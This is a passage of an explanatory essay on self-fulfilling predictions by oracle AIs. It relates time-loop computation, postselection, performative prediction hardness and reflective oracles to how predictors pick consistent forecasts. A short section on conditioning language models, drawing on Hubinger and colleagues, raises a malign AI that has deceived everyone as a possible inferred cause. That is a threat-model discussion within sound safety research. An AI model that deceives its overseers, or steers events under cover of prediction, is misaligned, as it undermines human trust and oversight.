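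Deutsch thought it natural to assume that time loops, if they exist, avoid the hard computations in some such way. Aaronson and colleagues regard this as an open question about the laws of physics. If people could build a computer that acted directly on the most basic components of matter, there might be no spurious state that let the loop avoid the computation, and the loop would have to solve the problem. If every reliable bit of memory needed many physical parts, there might always be such a spurious state. Two sets of physical laws could therefore support equally powerful ordinary computers and still differ enormously in what their time loops could compute.

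What happens with an oracle AI can also differ from the intended procedure. The search with switches assumes that readers test the announced setting and report the result honestly. If some announcement would lead them to skip the test and just copy the number down, that announcement is also a fixed point, but it doesn't solve the search problem.

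## What does postselection add, and which predictors postselect?

Postselection means keeping only the runs of a random process in which a chosen event happened. Suppose it rains on 200 of 1,000 mornings, and a commuter is late on half of the rainy mornings and 5% of the dry ones. That makes 100 late mornings with rain and 40 without. Keeping only these 140 late mornings raises the share with rain from 20% to 71%. Selecting for lateness changes the odds of rain even though the rain came earlier and lateness doesn't cause it.

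The 71% is an ordinary conditional probability, and dividing by 140 instead of 1,000 is the renormalising step. In practice, postselecting on a rare event takes many runs. If the event happens once in a million runs, it takes about a million runs on average to get one to keep. Theorists who study what postselection could compute ignore the discarded runs, and *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) describes the resulting computers as having "free retries".

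### Loops that discard inconsistent histories

*Closed Timelike Curves via Postselection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2011) proposed an alternative to Deutsch's condition for time loops. The loop begins in some starting state, and a run of the computation counts only if it returns the loop to that state. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the starting state. If the search with switches always started from setting 3, for example, no other setting could survive. Lloyd and colleagues start with two quantum systems in a maximally entangled state, so matching measurements on the two agree perfectly. One system goes round the loop, the other stays behind as a record, and the pair must end in its initial state. Lloyd and colleagues note that a classical version can use correlated copies.

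The classical version also describes an oracle that announces one outcome. The oracle draws a guess y with probability q(y), keeps a copy and announces it. Let K(z|y) be the probability that outcome z follows announcement y. A run survives only if the outcome matches the copy, so the probability of guessing y and surviving is q(y) × K(y|y). Dividing by the total over all possible guesses gives the share of surviving runs that contain y:

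P(y) = q(y)K(y|y) / Σ q(z)K(z|z)

Suppose a music site predicts which of three songs will top tomorrow's chart. Announcing a song makes it win with probability 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Postselection keeps only the runs in which the announced song wins. If the site guesses uniformly, A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of those runs. If it guesses A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the probabilities of announcing each song and having it win are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so B becomes the most common song in the remaining runs, at about 43%.

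Postselection requires initial guesses q, which Deutsch's condition does not use. Given q, it yields a single distribution, where Deutsch's condition may allow many. Postselection also discards every run in which the announced outcome doesn't occur. For example, if announcing C usually makes A win, those runs add to A's frequency only under Deutsch's condition.

With postselection, the announcement matches the outcome in every surviving run, whereas Deutsch's condition requires only that their frequencies match. *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) describes this as the main conceptual difference between the two models. Deutsch's loops preserve only the traveller's own statistics, while postselected loops also preserve the traveller's correlations with the rest of the world.

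The search loop, which returns a solution unchanged and raises any other number by one, gives a concrete comparison. Take three switches, and suppose that settings 2 and 5 obey every rule. Deutsch consistency allows all the probability on 2, all of it on 5, or any mixture. With postselection and a uniform guess, each number comes up with probability 1/8. A guess of 0 comes back as 1, so that run drops out, and the other five non-solutions drop out in the same way. The guesses 2 and 5 come back unchanged. A quarter of all runs survive, and each solution appears in half of them. (Deutsch's averaging procedure, started from the same uniform distribution, gives 5/8 to setting 2, because 6, 7, 0 and 1 all lead there, and only 3/8 to setting 5.)

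### When no run survives

If the switches have no solution, every guess comes back changed, so postselection discards them all and the formula divides zero by zero. The contrarian depositor causes the same failure, because K(y|y) is zero for both "run" and "no run". For such cases, Lloyd and colleagues add the rule that events with no consistent history don't happen.

Any real device can fail, and postselection can make rare failures much more likely. Suppose the scientist's bomb is a dud once in a million times, and his time machine fails to send it once in a thousand times. The history is consistent only if the bomb arrives and is a dud, or doesn't arrive because the machine failed. If we start by treating arrival and non-arrival as equally likely, machine failures outnumber duds by about a thousand to one among the consistent histories. The grandfather lives in all of these histories,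 usually because of the more likely fault.

Lloyd and colleagues simulated this with single photons. A photon's polarisation represented the traveller going forward in time, and its path represented the traveller going back. A rotatable plate acted as a "quantum gun" that could flip the polarisation, and two probes recorded the polarisation before and after the shot. The experimenters kept only the photons that ended in the entangled state they started in. As they improved the gun's aim, fewer photons passed the selection. At the gun's most accurate setting, the probability that the probes recorded a successful flip was 0.01 ± 0.04. Nothing travelled back in time, so the experiment illustrates the rule but doesn't show whether a real time loop would follow it.

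*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Aaronson, 2005) adds an unlikely fallback for the case with no solution. With probability 2^(−2n), where n is the number of switches, the computer does nothing and the run counts as a survivor. Otherwise, it guesses a setting, and the run survives only if the setting works. For three switches, the fallback has probability 1/64, or 8/512. If exactly one setting works, the computer guesses it with probability 63/64 × 1/8, or 63/512, so the solution appears in 63 of every 71 surviving runs, about 89%. If no setting works, only fallback runs survive. For 100 switches with at least one solution, the fallback accounts for at most about 2^(−100) of surviving runs.

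An oracle could use a blank page in the same way, by always counting it as accurate but very rarely guessing it. Most of the surviving runs would then have a blank page only when nothing else the oracle could print had a reasonable chance of coming true.

### The power of free retries

Postselection lets a computer solve any NP problem because proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The computer guesses a solution at random, checks it and keeps the run if the guess passes. The fallback covers the case where no solution exists. For a problem to be in BPP_path, the class for randomised computers with postselection, at least two thirds of the surviving runs must give the right answer. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* places the class between MA, a randomised generalisation of NP, and PP.

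BPP_path lies within PP because the answer of every discarded run can be replaced with a fair coin toss between "yes" and "no". These runs then contribute equally to both sides, so the overall probability of "yes" exceeds one half exactly when the surviving "yes" runs outweigh the surviving "no" runs. Deciding whether such a probability exceeds one half is a PP problem.

Aaronson proved that PostBQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve with postselection, equals PP. The proof has to show that such a computer can tell whether at least half of the 2^n settings of the switches obey every rule. Let s be the number that do.

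A quantum computer gives each possible state an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative and whose square gives the probability of the state. Amplitudes can cancel when added, but ordinary probabilities can't because they are never negative. Aaronson's algorithm prepares a quantum bit whose amplitudes for 0 and 1 are in the ratio 2^n − s to s. A standard operation then turns the two amplitudes into their sum and their difference. The difference is proportional to 2^n − 2s, so it is positive if fewer than half of the settings work, and zero or negative otherwise.

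Squaring the amplitude would hide its sign, so the algorithm compares it with s. It uses postselection to produce a quantum bit with amplitudes proportional to s and r(2^n − 2s)/√2, where r is any power of two from 2^(−n) to 2^n. For three switches with s = 3 and r = 2, the amplitudes are nearly equal, in the ratio 3 to 2.83. With s = 5, the ratio is 5 to −2.83, and no r can make them equal. If the solutions are a minority, a measurement that tests for equal amplitudes succeeds with probability above 97% for some r. Otherwise, it succeeds with probability at most 50% for every r. Repeating the test about n times for each r is enough to determine whether the solutions are a minority.

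In *PostBQP Postscripts*, Aaronson later corrected the definition of the class. Some exotic quantum operations can make the surviving runs so improbable that the proof that PostBQP is contained in PP fails. The theorem holds for all normally used operations.

If PP is smaller than PSPACE, as most complexity theorists believe, postselected loops are weaker than Deutsch's. The two differ, for example, on Fortnow's loop for PSPACE. If the computation has more than one step, no configuration comes back unchanged, so postselection discards every run.

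The width of the loop also stops mattering, because a single looping quantum bit is enough (Brun and Wilde, 2010, *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed timelike curves*). The computer makes its guess outside the loop and flips the looping bit if the guess is wrong. A flipped bit doesn't match its starting value, so every wrong guess creates a grandfather paradox and disappears.

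With no limit on time or memory, the power of postselection depends on whether it can discard runs that never end. Aaronson and colleagues first require every program to stop with probability 1, in which case postselection adds nothing to what an ordinary computer can compute. The ordinary computer tries sequences of coin tosses until it finds one that leads to a run postselection would keep. The probability of that sequence is a lower bound on the probability that a run is kept. The computer then simulates the program until the unfinished runs have a total probability of less than a tenth of that bound, and compares the "yes" and "no" answers so far.

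Postselection solves the halting problem if runs may go on forever and the user may discard those that do. To test whether a program halts, the computer immediately outputs "no" with probability 1%, and otherwise runs the program and outputs "yes" if it halts. If the program halts, 99% of the finished runs output "yes". If it doesn't, the only runs that finish are those that output "no". An unlimited Deutsch loop can do more, because it lets later questions about halting depend on earlier answers, while postselection requires all the questions to be asked in one batch.

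### Selection also changes the question

Bennett and colleagues objected that the answers from Deutsch's loops may not match a randomly chosen question. In a postselected loop, a guess of 2 survives only if the referee's coin picked the puzzle whose solution is 2, so every surviving answer is correct.

However, the coin may no longer be fair among the surviving runs. If one puzzle has one solution and the other has three, guesses succeed three times as often on the second, so it appears in three quarters of those runs. In *PostBQP Postscripts*, Aaronson describes an error of this kind that O'Donnell and Say found in his original paper. He had argued that a computer could choose questions at random and use postselection to answer them, but postselection also changes how often each question appears.

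The same effect can change the odds of events that happen before the loop is built. Brun and Wilde consider a measurement with two results that would normally be equally likely, one of which would later cause a paradox in a postselected loop. If the rule holds exactly, the measurement must give the other result. In principle, strange statistics today could therefore reveal a future time loop.

### Predictors that condition on the future

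An oracle AI can discard histories in its own model of the world, though not in the world itself. The most direct way to do this is to draft many predictions, simulate how readers would react to each, and reject the drafts that fail.

A prompt can have the same effect as postselection. Suppose someone asks a language model to complete the sentence "The forecast that the newspaper printed on Monday, which came true on Tuesday, was". An ideal predictor would weight each forecast y by how often newspapers print it, q(y), and by the chance that it comes true once printed, K(y|y), which is the formula for a postselected loop.

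A predictor can be right in every surviving run and still be wrong in the real world, where it can't discard the runs in which it fails. If the music site draws a song from the postselected distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% and publishes it, the prediction comes true with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, compared with 33% for a uniform guess. The prediction is sure to come true only if the winner depends only on the announcement and the site models that dependence correctly.

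Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, applied conditioning to large language models in general. They treat such a model as predicting what a "camera" will record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt specifies part of the recording. The model infers which hidden states of the world would most likely have produced it, and predicts what else the camera would show. For instance, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use this inference for safety research, by conditioning on signs that human researchers had made progress and reading what those researchers would have written.

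They stress that prompts can supply observations but can't directly supply facts. A user can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. The recording would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a convincing screen in front of the camera.

### The likeliest route to an observation

Conditioning favours the causes that most probably led to the observation, which may not be the ones the user had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model conditioned on the fact that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. The model might infer that he went home to his family if it has little information about him, but might infer an earthquake if its data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area.

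Suppose a user wants a predictor to write a textbook that explains how to make advanced AI safe. The user first conditions on a web page that claims to contain such a book, and then also on specialists publishing signed reviews that endorse it. With some invented probabilities, the arithmetic might look like this:

| Explanation for the page | Worlds per million | Share given the page | Chance of signed reviews | Share given the page and reviews |
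|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct textbook | 1 | 2% | 90% | 35% |
| A parody | 50 | 94% | 0.1% | 2% |
| A fraud that can fool specialists | 2 | 4% | 80% | 63% |

Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding observations like the reviews to rule out jokes and fiction. This works here because specialists rarely endorse a parody, but it does little to rule out the fraud, which would also get good reviews. More evidence helps only if it is more likely under the intended explanation than under the alternatives.

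They worry most about conditions that are very improbable in the present, because these make bizarre explanations comparatively likely, including a malign AI that has deceived everyone. The predictor could also make the less alarming inference that the prompt describes a world in which the research is further along.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a physical version of the problem in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His imaginary *outcome pump* contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user who wants to rescue his mother from a burning building asks for her to end up far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The pump keeps histories in which the distance increases, in proportion to their original probability. It has no intentions, and the user's wish that she survive isn't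 part of the condition.

Unlike the pump, which selects among real histories, a conditioned predictor selects among hypothetical ones and only outputs text. An explosion in one of those hypothetical histories would harm nobody unless people acted on a plan that led to a real one.

Wishing for a very unlikely outcome would also select for faults in the pump itself. Suppose the outcome has a probability of one in a trillion, and the pump has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down and letting time continue without that outcome. Breakdowns then make up about 99.9% of the histories that remain.

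### What a trained model computes

A trained model's approximation to a conditional distribution can differ greatly from the exact distribution. For example, a prompt might list rules for 100 switches, followed by a statement that a completely reliable checker has approved the setting printed below. The exact distribution puts all its probability on settings that obey every rule. A fast program that could sample from it for every such list could solve every problem in NP quickly, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. When a trained model can't find a solution, it may print a setting that looks like one but breaks some of the rules.

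Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model claimed a full solution and described it only in general terms. Attributing the report to ARC made a claim of success more likely, but Hubinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

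They also asked a related model whether newspaper articles with various dates were authentic. It accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections even when the date fell in an odd-numbered year, although an exact predictor would have used the fact that the United States holds no midterms in those years. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether conditioning still describes models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards outputs people prefer.

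Conditioning on a rare event can turn a small error in a model into a large one. Suppose a predictor estimates that the fraudulent textbook exists in four worlds per million when the true figure is two. This error would hardly affect its predictions of ordinary web pages, so training on such pages would do little to correct it. But when the user conditions on both the page and the reviews, the error lowers the predicted probability that the textbook is correct from 35% to 22%.

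## Can an ordinary computer find a self-consistent prediction?

In the time-loop models, the physics guarantees a consistent state, so no computer has to find it. An oracle AI runs on an ordinary computer and has to calculate its announcement before the event. The time-loop theorems therefore also show how much computation an oracle could need to deliver the self-consistent predictions it promises.

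### The time-loop theorem in reverse

Imagine a fast oracle that comes with a guarantee: whatever readers do with its announcements, it will be right in distribution. Some experimenters want to know who wins a large game in which two players take turns setting switches, which is a question in PSPACE. They could get the answer from the oracle as follows:

1. They write a program that would settle the game using a modest amount of memory and an enormous amount of time.
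2. They turn it into Fortnow's loop program, C, which advances a snapshot of the first program by one step and records its final answer in the control bit.
3. They promise to run C once on whatever string the oracle announces, and to print the resulting string in tomorrow's newspaper.
4. They ask the oracle which string the newspaper will print, and read the control bit in its announcement.

Whenever the oracle announces a string x, the newspaper prints C(x). To be right in distribution, the oracle must draw its announcements from a stationary distribution of C. Fortnow's program has only one stationary distribution, and every string drawn from it has the correct control bit. A single announcement therefore reveals the game's outcome, and the experimenters never run the long computation.

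If the oracle could do this quickly for every such game, fast randomised computers could solve every problem in PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. So a fast oracle must sometimes be wrong, decline to answer, or face people who react in simpler ways. Aaronson and Watrous don't discuss predictors, so this is an inference from their theorem. It also assumes that the experimenters keep their promise and that the oracle knows they will.

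An oracle's task is easier, but still very hard, if it must be right every time only when some announcement would make that possible. If the experimenters promise to treat its announcement as the search loop treats a setting of the switches, the oracle must find a solution whenever one exists. It could therefore solve every problem in NP.

A slow oracle could keep the first guarantee by simulating the loop, as in the PSPACE proof. For strings of 100 bits, that would take 40,000 years on a computer that runs C 10^18 times per second, so the oracle would not finish before the experimenters' newspaper comes out tomorrow.

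### Nearly right in distribution

The oracle needs much less computation if it can be slightly wrong. Deutsch's averaging argument also gives a fast way to get close to a consistent distribution. The oracle starts from any string, simulates 1,000 passes of C, and announces one of strings 1 to 1,000 at random. The newspaper then prints one of strings 2 to 1,001, each equally often. Even if no string repeats, the two distributions differ by only 0.1%, because only string 1 is never printed and only string 1,001 is never announced. The same method works for readers who react randomly, and N simulated passes always keep the gap to 1/N or less.

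The experimenters learn nothing from such an oracle. If their program needs 10^30 steps, it won't finish within the first 1,000, so the control bit keeps whatever value the oracle gave it at the start. The frequencies of announcements and outcomes can match almost perfectly even when every announcement contains the same false answer. The hardness result concerns exact or extremely precise consistency, and an oracle with a 0.1% tolerance gives no assurance that its answers are correct.

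With some audiences, even the precise version is easy to solve. Suppose something unrelated to the announcement determines the outcome on 10% of days. Each simulated pass multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.9, so less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 passes. The experimenters' promise is difficult for the oracle because it makes tomorrow's newspaper depend on the announcement completely and in every detail.

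### Publishing one probability

An oracle that publishes a probability p has to solve f(p) = p. For a single yes-or-no event with a continuous reaction function f, it can do this by bisection. It first tests 50%. If publishing 50% would make the event's probability lower than 50%, a solution lies below 50%, so the oracle keeps the lower half of the range. Otherwise it keeps the upper half. It then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining range.

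For the bank run with accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, the search goes like this:

| Forecast tested | Resulting probability | Range kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 0% to 50% |
| 25% | 19.9% | 0% to 25% |
| 12.5% | 11.1% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 6.25% | 8.8% | 6.25% to 12.5% |

The range is closing in on 10%. Twenty tests narrow it to about a millionth, but in each test the oracle must work out how the depositors would react to the number being tested, which may be the hardest part in practice.

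Bisection fails when the forecasts are linked. Suppose the newspaper publishes the probability of a run at each of 50 banks, and depositors at every bank read the whole list. If the figure for one bank is too high, lowering it changes what happens at the other 49, so the oracle can't discard half of the possible lists after one test.

### Following a path to a fixed point

The music site that predicts which of three songs will top the chart can illustrate a search for linked probabilities. Suppose the site now publishes a probability for each song. Every possible forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty that A, B or C will win. We can divide this triangle into many small ones and label each of their corners with a song that has a positive published probability and whose actual probability, if that forecast were published, would be no higher. Such a song always exists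 because the published and actual probabilities each add up to one.

A small triangle with all three labels contains a nearly accurate forecast. Close to it, none of the three songs has an actual probability noticeably higher than its published one. Because the probabilities add up to one, none can be much lower either.

To find such a triangle, the site can start on the side where C has probability zero. Every label there is A or B, with A at one end and B at the other, so somewhere along the side an A is next to a B. Any edge between an A and a B counts as a door, and the site goes through this one into the small triangle behind it. If the third corner is labeled C, the search is over. If it is labeled A or B, the triangle has exactly one other door, and the site goes through that. The walk never enters the same triangle twice, so it must end. It may end by leaving through another door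 on the side where it began, but the number of doors there is odd, so at least one of them leads to a triangle with all three labels.

*PPAD* is the class of search problems that a computer can translate into following such a path. The next step is always quick to find, but the path may be exponentially long. With steps of 1%, three songs give 10,000 small triangles, while twenty songs give about 10^38 of the corresponding cells. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. One such problem is approximating a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player in a game such that no player could do better by changing only their own. PPAD problems are probably easier than the hardest problems in NP, because a solution always exists and is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for them.

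### The change at ρ = 1

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, found how strongly people must react before the search becomes this hard. They consider a predictor described by d numbers, written x. Using it leads to data with distribution D(x). The predictor is *performatively stable* if no other choice of x would score better with D(x) held fixed. If the score is the squared distance between x and the data, the best choice for fixed data is their average, so a forecast is stable when it equals the average outcome it brings about. This is the fixed-point condition again.

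Their measure of the strength of the reaction is ρ = Lβ/α, where:

- L is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in x.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or x changes by one unit.
- α measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum.

If x changes by a small amount δ, the data shift by at most Lδ. The slope of the loss then changes by at most βLδ, which moves the best x by at most βLδ/α, or ρδ. For squared distance, α and β are both 1, so ρ equals L and corresponds to the Lipschitz constant of the reaction function.

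When ρ is below 1, repeatedly refitting the predictor to the data it has just produced converges to the only stable point. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 20 rounds at ρ = 0.5 and about 1,375 at ρ = 0.99. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1.

Their proof turns a hard fixed-point problem into a mild-looking audience. Let T be any reaction function whose fixed points are hard to find, and define a new one:

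g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

With λ = 0.01, people's behavior is a weighted average of the forecast (99%) and the output of T (1%). The function g has the same fixed points as T, but ρ is now at most 1 + λK, where K is the Lipschitz constant of T. A small enough λ therefore brings this bound as close to 1 as desired.

Under this disguise, a small error in g corresponds to a larger one in T, because the difference between g(x) and x is only λ times the difference between T(x) and x. With λ = 0.01, a forecaster who wants a fixed point of T to within 1% must find one of g to within 0.01%. If the forecasts are probabilities, even a careless one is accurate for this audience to within one percentage point, but removing the last fraction of a point is hard. At higher ρ the problem can be hard at looser tolerances too, and if ρ exceeds 1 by a constant amount, it stays PPAD-hard even at a fixed, fairly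 crude tolerance.

The result holds even with squared-distance loss and a linear shift in the data, g(x) = Ax + b. School algebra can solve x = Ax + b when x has no limits, but Anagnostides and colleagues restrict each of its d numbers to values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem hard. Some of the numbers will be stuck at 0, some at 1, and the rest in between. For 50 numbers there are 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, such combinations, and whether one number gets stuck depends on all the others.

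In this setting, finding a point that is stable to within ε is PPAD-hard for ρ of about 1 + 68ε, or 1.068 when ε is 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas that handles ρ up to roughly 1 + ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. The border between easy and hard is therefore known up to the constant multiplying ε. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but it works only for ρ up to about 1 + ε^4.

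Another of their results doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. Suppose the forecaster can't inspect the audience's reasoning and can only try a forecast and see which forecast would have been best for the resulting data. For ρ slightly above 1, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with d. The PPAD result also applies to a forecaster with a complete description of the audience.

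The bank-run function has a slope of up to 1.245, but its fixed point is still easy to find because bisection works on a single number however steep the curve is. With two numbers, the problem is already PPAD-hard if the forecaster wants exponentially small errors. These hardness results concern the worst case. Anagnostides and colleagues don't show that real depositors or voters react in ways that produce hard cases, and an audience that amplifies forecasts may still have a fixed point that is easy to find.

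### Calibration is cheaper

Perdomo's result seems to support the opposite conclusion, since he shows that a forecaster can predict social events efficiently no matter how its predictions influence them. His standard of accuracy is a version of *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Perdomo's version uses a list of checks. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the forecast, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each check is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes it if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. If c is always 1, the check compares only the overall averages of forecasts and outcomes. If c is 1 for smokers over sixty and 0 for everyone else, the check makes the same comparison within that group.

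The algorithm he uses for illustration, K29, comes from work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2005. Before each forecast, it looks back at its past errors y − p and adds them up, giving more weight to errors made on similar people with similar forecasts. This produces a total S(p) for every number p that it might publish. A positive total means that forecasts like p have been too low. The algorithm then does one of three things:

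- If S(1) is zero or positive, it predicts 100%.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, it predicts 0%.
- Otherwise, it uses bisection to find a p for which S(p) = 0.

Whatever happens next, the new error can't add to the existing bias. At 100% the error can only be zero or negative, at 0% it can only be zero or positive, and at a balance point there is no bias. The accumulated error on each check therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The argument holds however people react, even if they are hostile.

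The simplest case is a single check on the overall average. Suppose the contrarian depositor starts a run whenever the forecast is below 50%. The total starts at zero, so the algorithm predicts 100%. No run follows, and the total falls to −1. The algorithm then predicts 0%, a run follows, and the total returns to zero. This cycle repeats forever. The average forecast and the frequency of runs are both 50%, but every forecast is as wrong as possible. Finer checks rule this out by testing high and low forecasts separately. The algorithm then has to keep its forecasts close to 50%, because the contrarian's responses would make any other forecast persistently wrong.

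Perdomo's finished predictor chooses at random among the forecasting rules that the procedure used during training. With 100 checks and a million observations, his bound puts the average error on every check below about 0.022, with 99% probability. Training requires people to react to actual forecasts, but the forecaster doesn't need a model of why they react that way. The method also allows a small change in the forecast to change people's reactions abruptly. In one of Perdomo's examples, school counsellors give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

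This is consistent with the PPAD result. Perdomo assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's characteristics and forecast, so the algorithm always searches along a single line, where bisection works. In the hard cases that Anagnostides and colleagues found, many numbers affect one another. A forecaster who had to publish 50 linked probabilities at once would have to search for a balance point in 50 dimensions, and problems of that form can be PPAD-hard. Perdomo's forecaster can also randomise and has to pass only the listed checks, whereas a fixed point is a single forecast that is accurate by itself.

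Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. In another of Perdomo's examples, the probability of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it passes every check that varies smoothly with the forecast, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, because the event happens about half the time. Always forecasting 0% would reduce that error to 0.01, because the event would happen only 1% of the time. Always forecasting 100% would do equally well, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

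Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass suitable checks are performatively stable, but this example shows that such forecasts may be far from *performatively optimal*. A forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best when its own effect on the outcome is taken into account. He concludes that a good forecaster should steer events as well as match them, but an oracle AI is supposed to avoid steering them.

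### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an "oracle" is an imaginary black box that a program can consult. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This oracle is a model of self-consistent prediction with unlimited time and memory.

Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The box must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the box may answer at random, with any odds.

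The last rule deals with programs that contradict the box. Suppose a program queries the box about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the box answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below one half, 1 − a would be above it, so the box would have to answer yes every time. If a were above one half, the box would have to answer no every time. Both cases contradict the assumed value of a, so a must be 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses reflective oracles in a theory of multi-agent learning, includes the same example.

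This program resembles the contrarian depositor with the sharp 50% threshold, for whom no published probability was accurate. The depositor could see exactly which side of 50% the forecast was on. A program can narrow down its own probability as far as it likes by asking repeated questions, but if it asks about the exact value, it may get a random answer. This randomness smooths out the jump at the threshold, so there is a fixed point again.

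Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a box exists, and there are many. A program that queries the box with the same question about itself and follows the answer is consistent with a = 0, a = 1/2 and a = 1, and the definition doesn't favour any of these. Similarly, players in a game who choose their moves by asking the box which move pays better always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle produces it.

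Conversely, finding consistent answers to a limited set of questions can be turned into a search for a Nash equilibrium, the kind of problem PPAD is known for. For n questions about programs that each consult the box at most B times, and only about those n questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an n(2B + 1)-player game whose equilibria give consistent answers. For the self-contradicting program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

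No ordinary computer can calculate the box's answers to every question. If one could, a program could calculate the box's answer about itself, without consulting the box, and do the opposite. The program's output would no longer be random, so the box would have to give a definite answer, and the program would make that answer false.

However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. A program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the current one is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number.

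Leike and colleagues also show that a reflective oracle can't be used in general to solve the halting problem, which makes it weaker than the unlimited time loops. If a program never stops, the box may give any answer, so its answer doesn't reveal whether the program stopped. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves a similar result for a simpler box. That box must correctly report a program's yes-or-no output if there is one, and may otherwise give either answer.

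Reflective oracles also allow a universal predictor to reason about itself. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that combines a very large class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Its forecasts normally take more computing power to calculate than the hypotheses have. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a version that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Another hypothesis in the class could therefore be "take the predictor's own forecast and raise it slightly in situations of this kind". If the predictor's forecasts were persistently too low there, this hypothesis's advantage over it would grow without limit. That can't happen, because the predictor does at least as well as every hypothesis in the class, up to a fixed margin that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. Kusum uses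 this kind of argument to prove a calibration property that holds for every sequence of outcomes, including sequences produced by people who read the forecasts.

An informal post, *Resource limited reflective oracles*, describes a computable version that only has to be accurate about programs that run within a fixed time limit. A program that queries the box about another program can't give it a higher limit, because a chain of such queries could then extend the time forever. But short programs can still share a long computation. Each does a few steps, then queries the box for the output of the next program, which starts from the resulting memory snapshot. This resembles Fortnow's loop, and it would let the box answer questions that need a lot of time but limited memory. The post is preliminary. It only sketches why such boxes exist and gives no upper limit on what they could compute.

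### What each promise costs

The computing requirements below are for the worst case. Except in the last row, they assume that the oracle can quickly work out how people would respond to any single announcement.

| Promise | Cost to an ordinary computer |
|---|---|
| Right every time, whenever some announcement would be | As hard as any problem in NP |
| Right in distribution, exactly | As hard as any problem in PSPACE |
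| Right in distribution, to within 1/N | N simulated responses |
| An accurate probability for one yes-or-no event, if the reaction is continuous | About 20 tests for an answer to within a millionth |
| Accurate probabilities for many linked events | Fast if ρ is clearly below 1; PPAD-complete just above 1, for small enough errors |
| Calibrated over time on a fixed list of checks, if each outcome depends only on its own forecast | Polynomial time, with an average error that shrinks like 1/√n after n observations |

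## When several predictions would come true, which one gets made?

The bank-run forecaster has three accurate answers, 10%, 60% and 90%, which all satisfy f(p) = p. The newspaper has to print one number, and which one it prints often depends on a detail of the method. The bisection search described earlier found 10% because it began by testing 50%, where the true figure comes out slightly lower. If it had begun by testing 70%, it would have ended at 90%.

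The table shows what several methods do with the same bank and depositors. The calculations are illustrative and based on the reaction function of Oesterheld and colleagues, who don't make this comparison.

| Method | Result for the bank | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Print a probability, observe the true figure, print that next, and repeat | 10% from any start below 60%, and 90% from any start above it | The starting point, and which fixed points are stable |
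| Announce "run" or "no run" at random so that frequencies match (Deutsch consistency) | "Run" on 60% of days | How often each announcement fails |
| Guess "run" or "no run" and discard the runs in which the guess is wrong (postselection) | "Run" in 51% of the surviving runs, from an even guess | The initial guess and, slightly, how often each announcement succeeds |
| Choose the most uncertain of the accurate probabilities | 60% | Entropy |

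### Printing the last true figure

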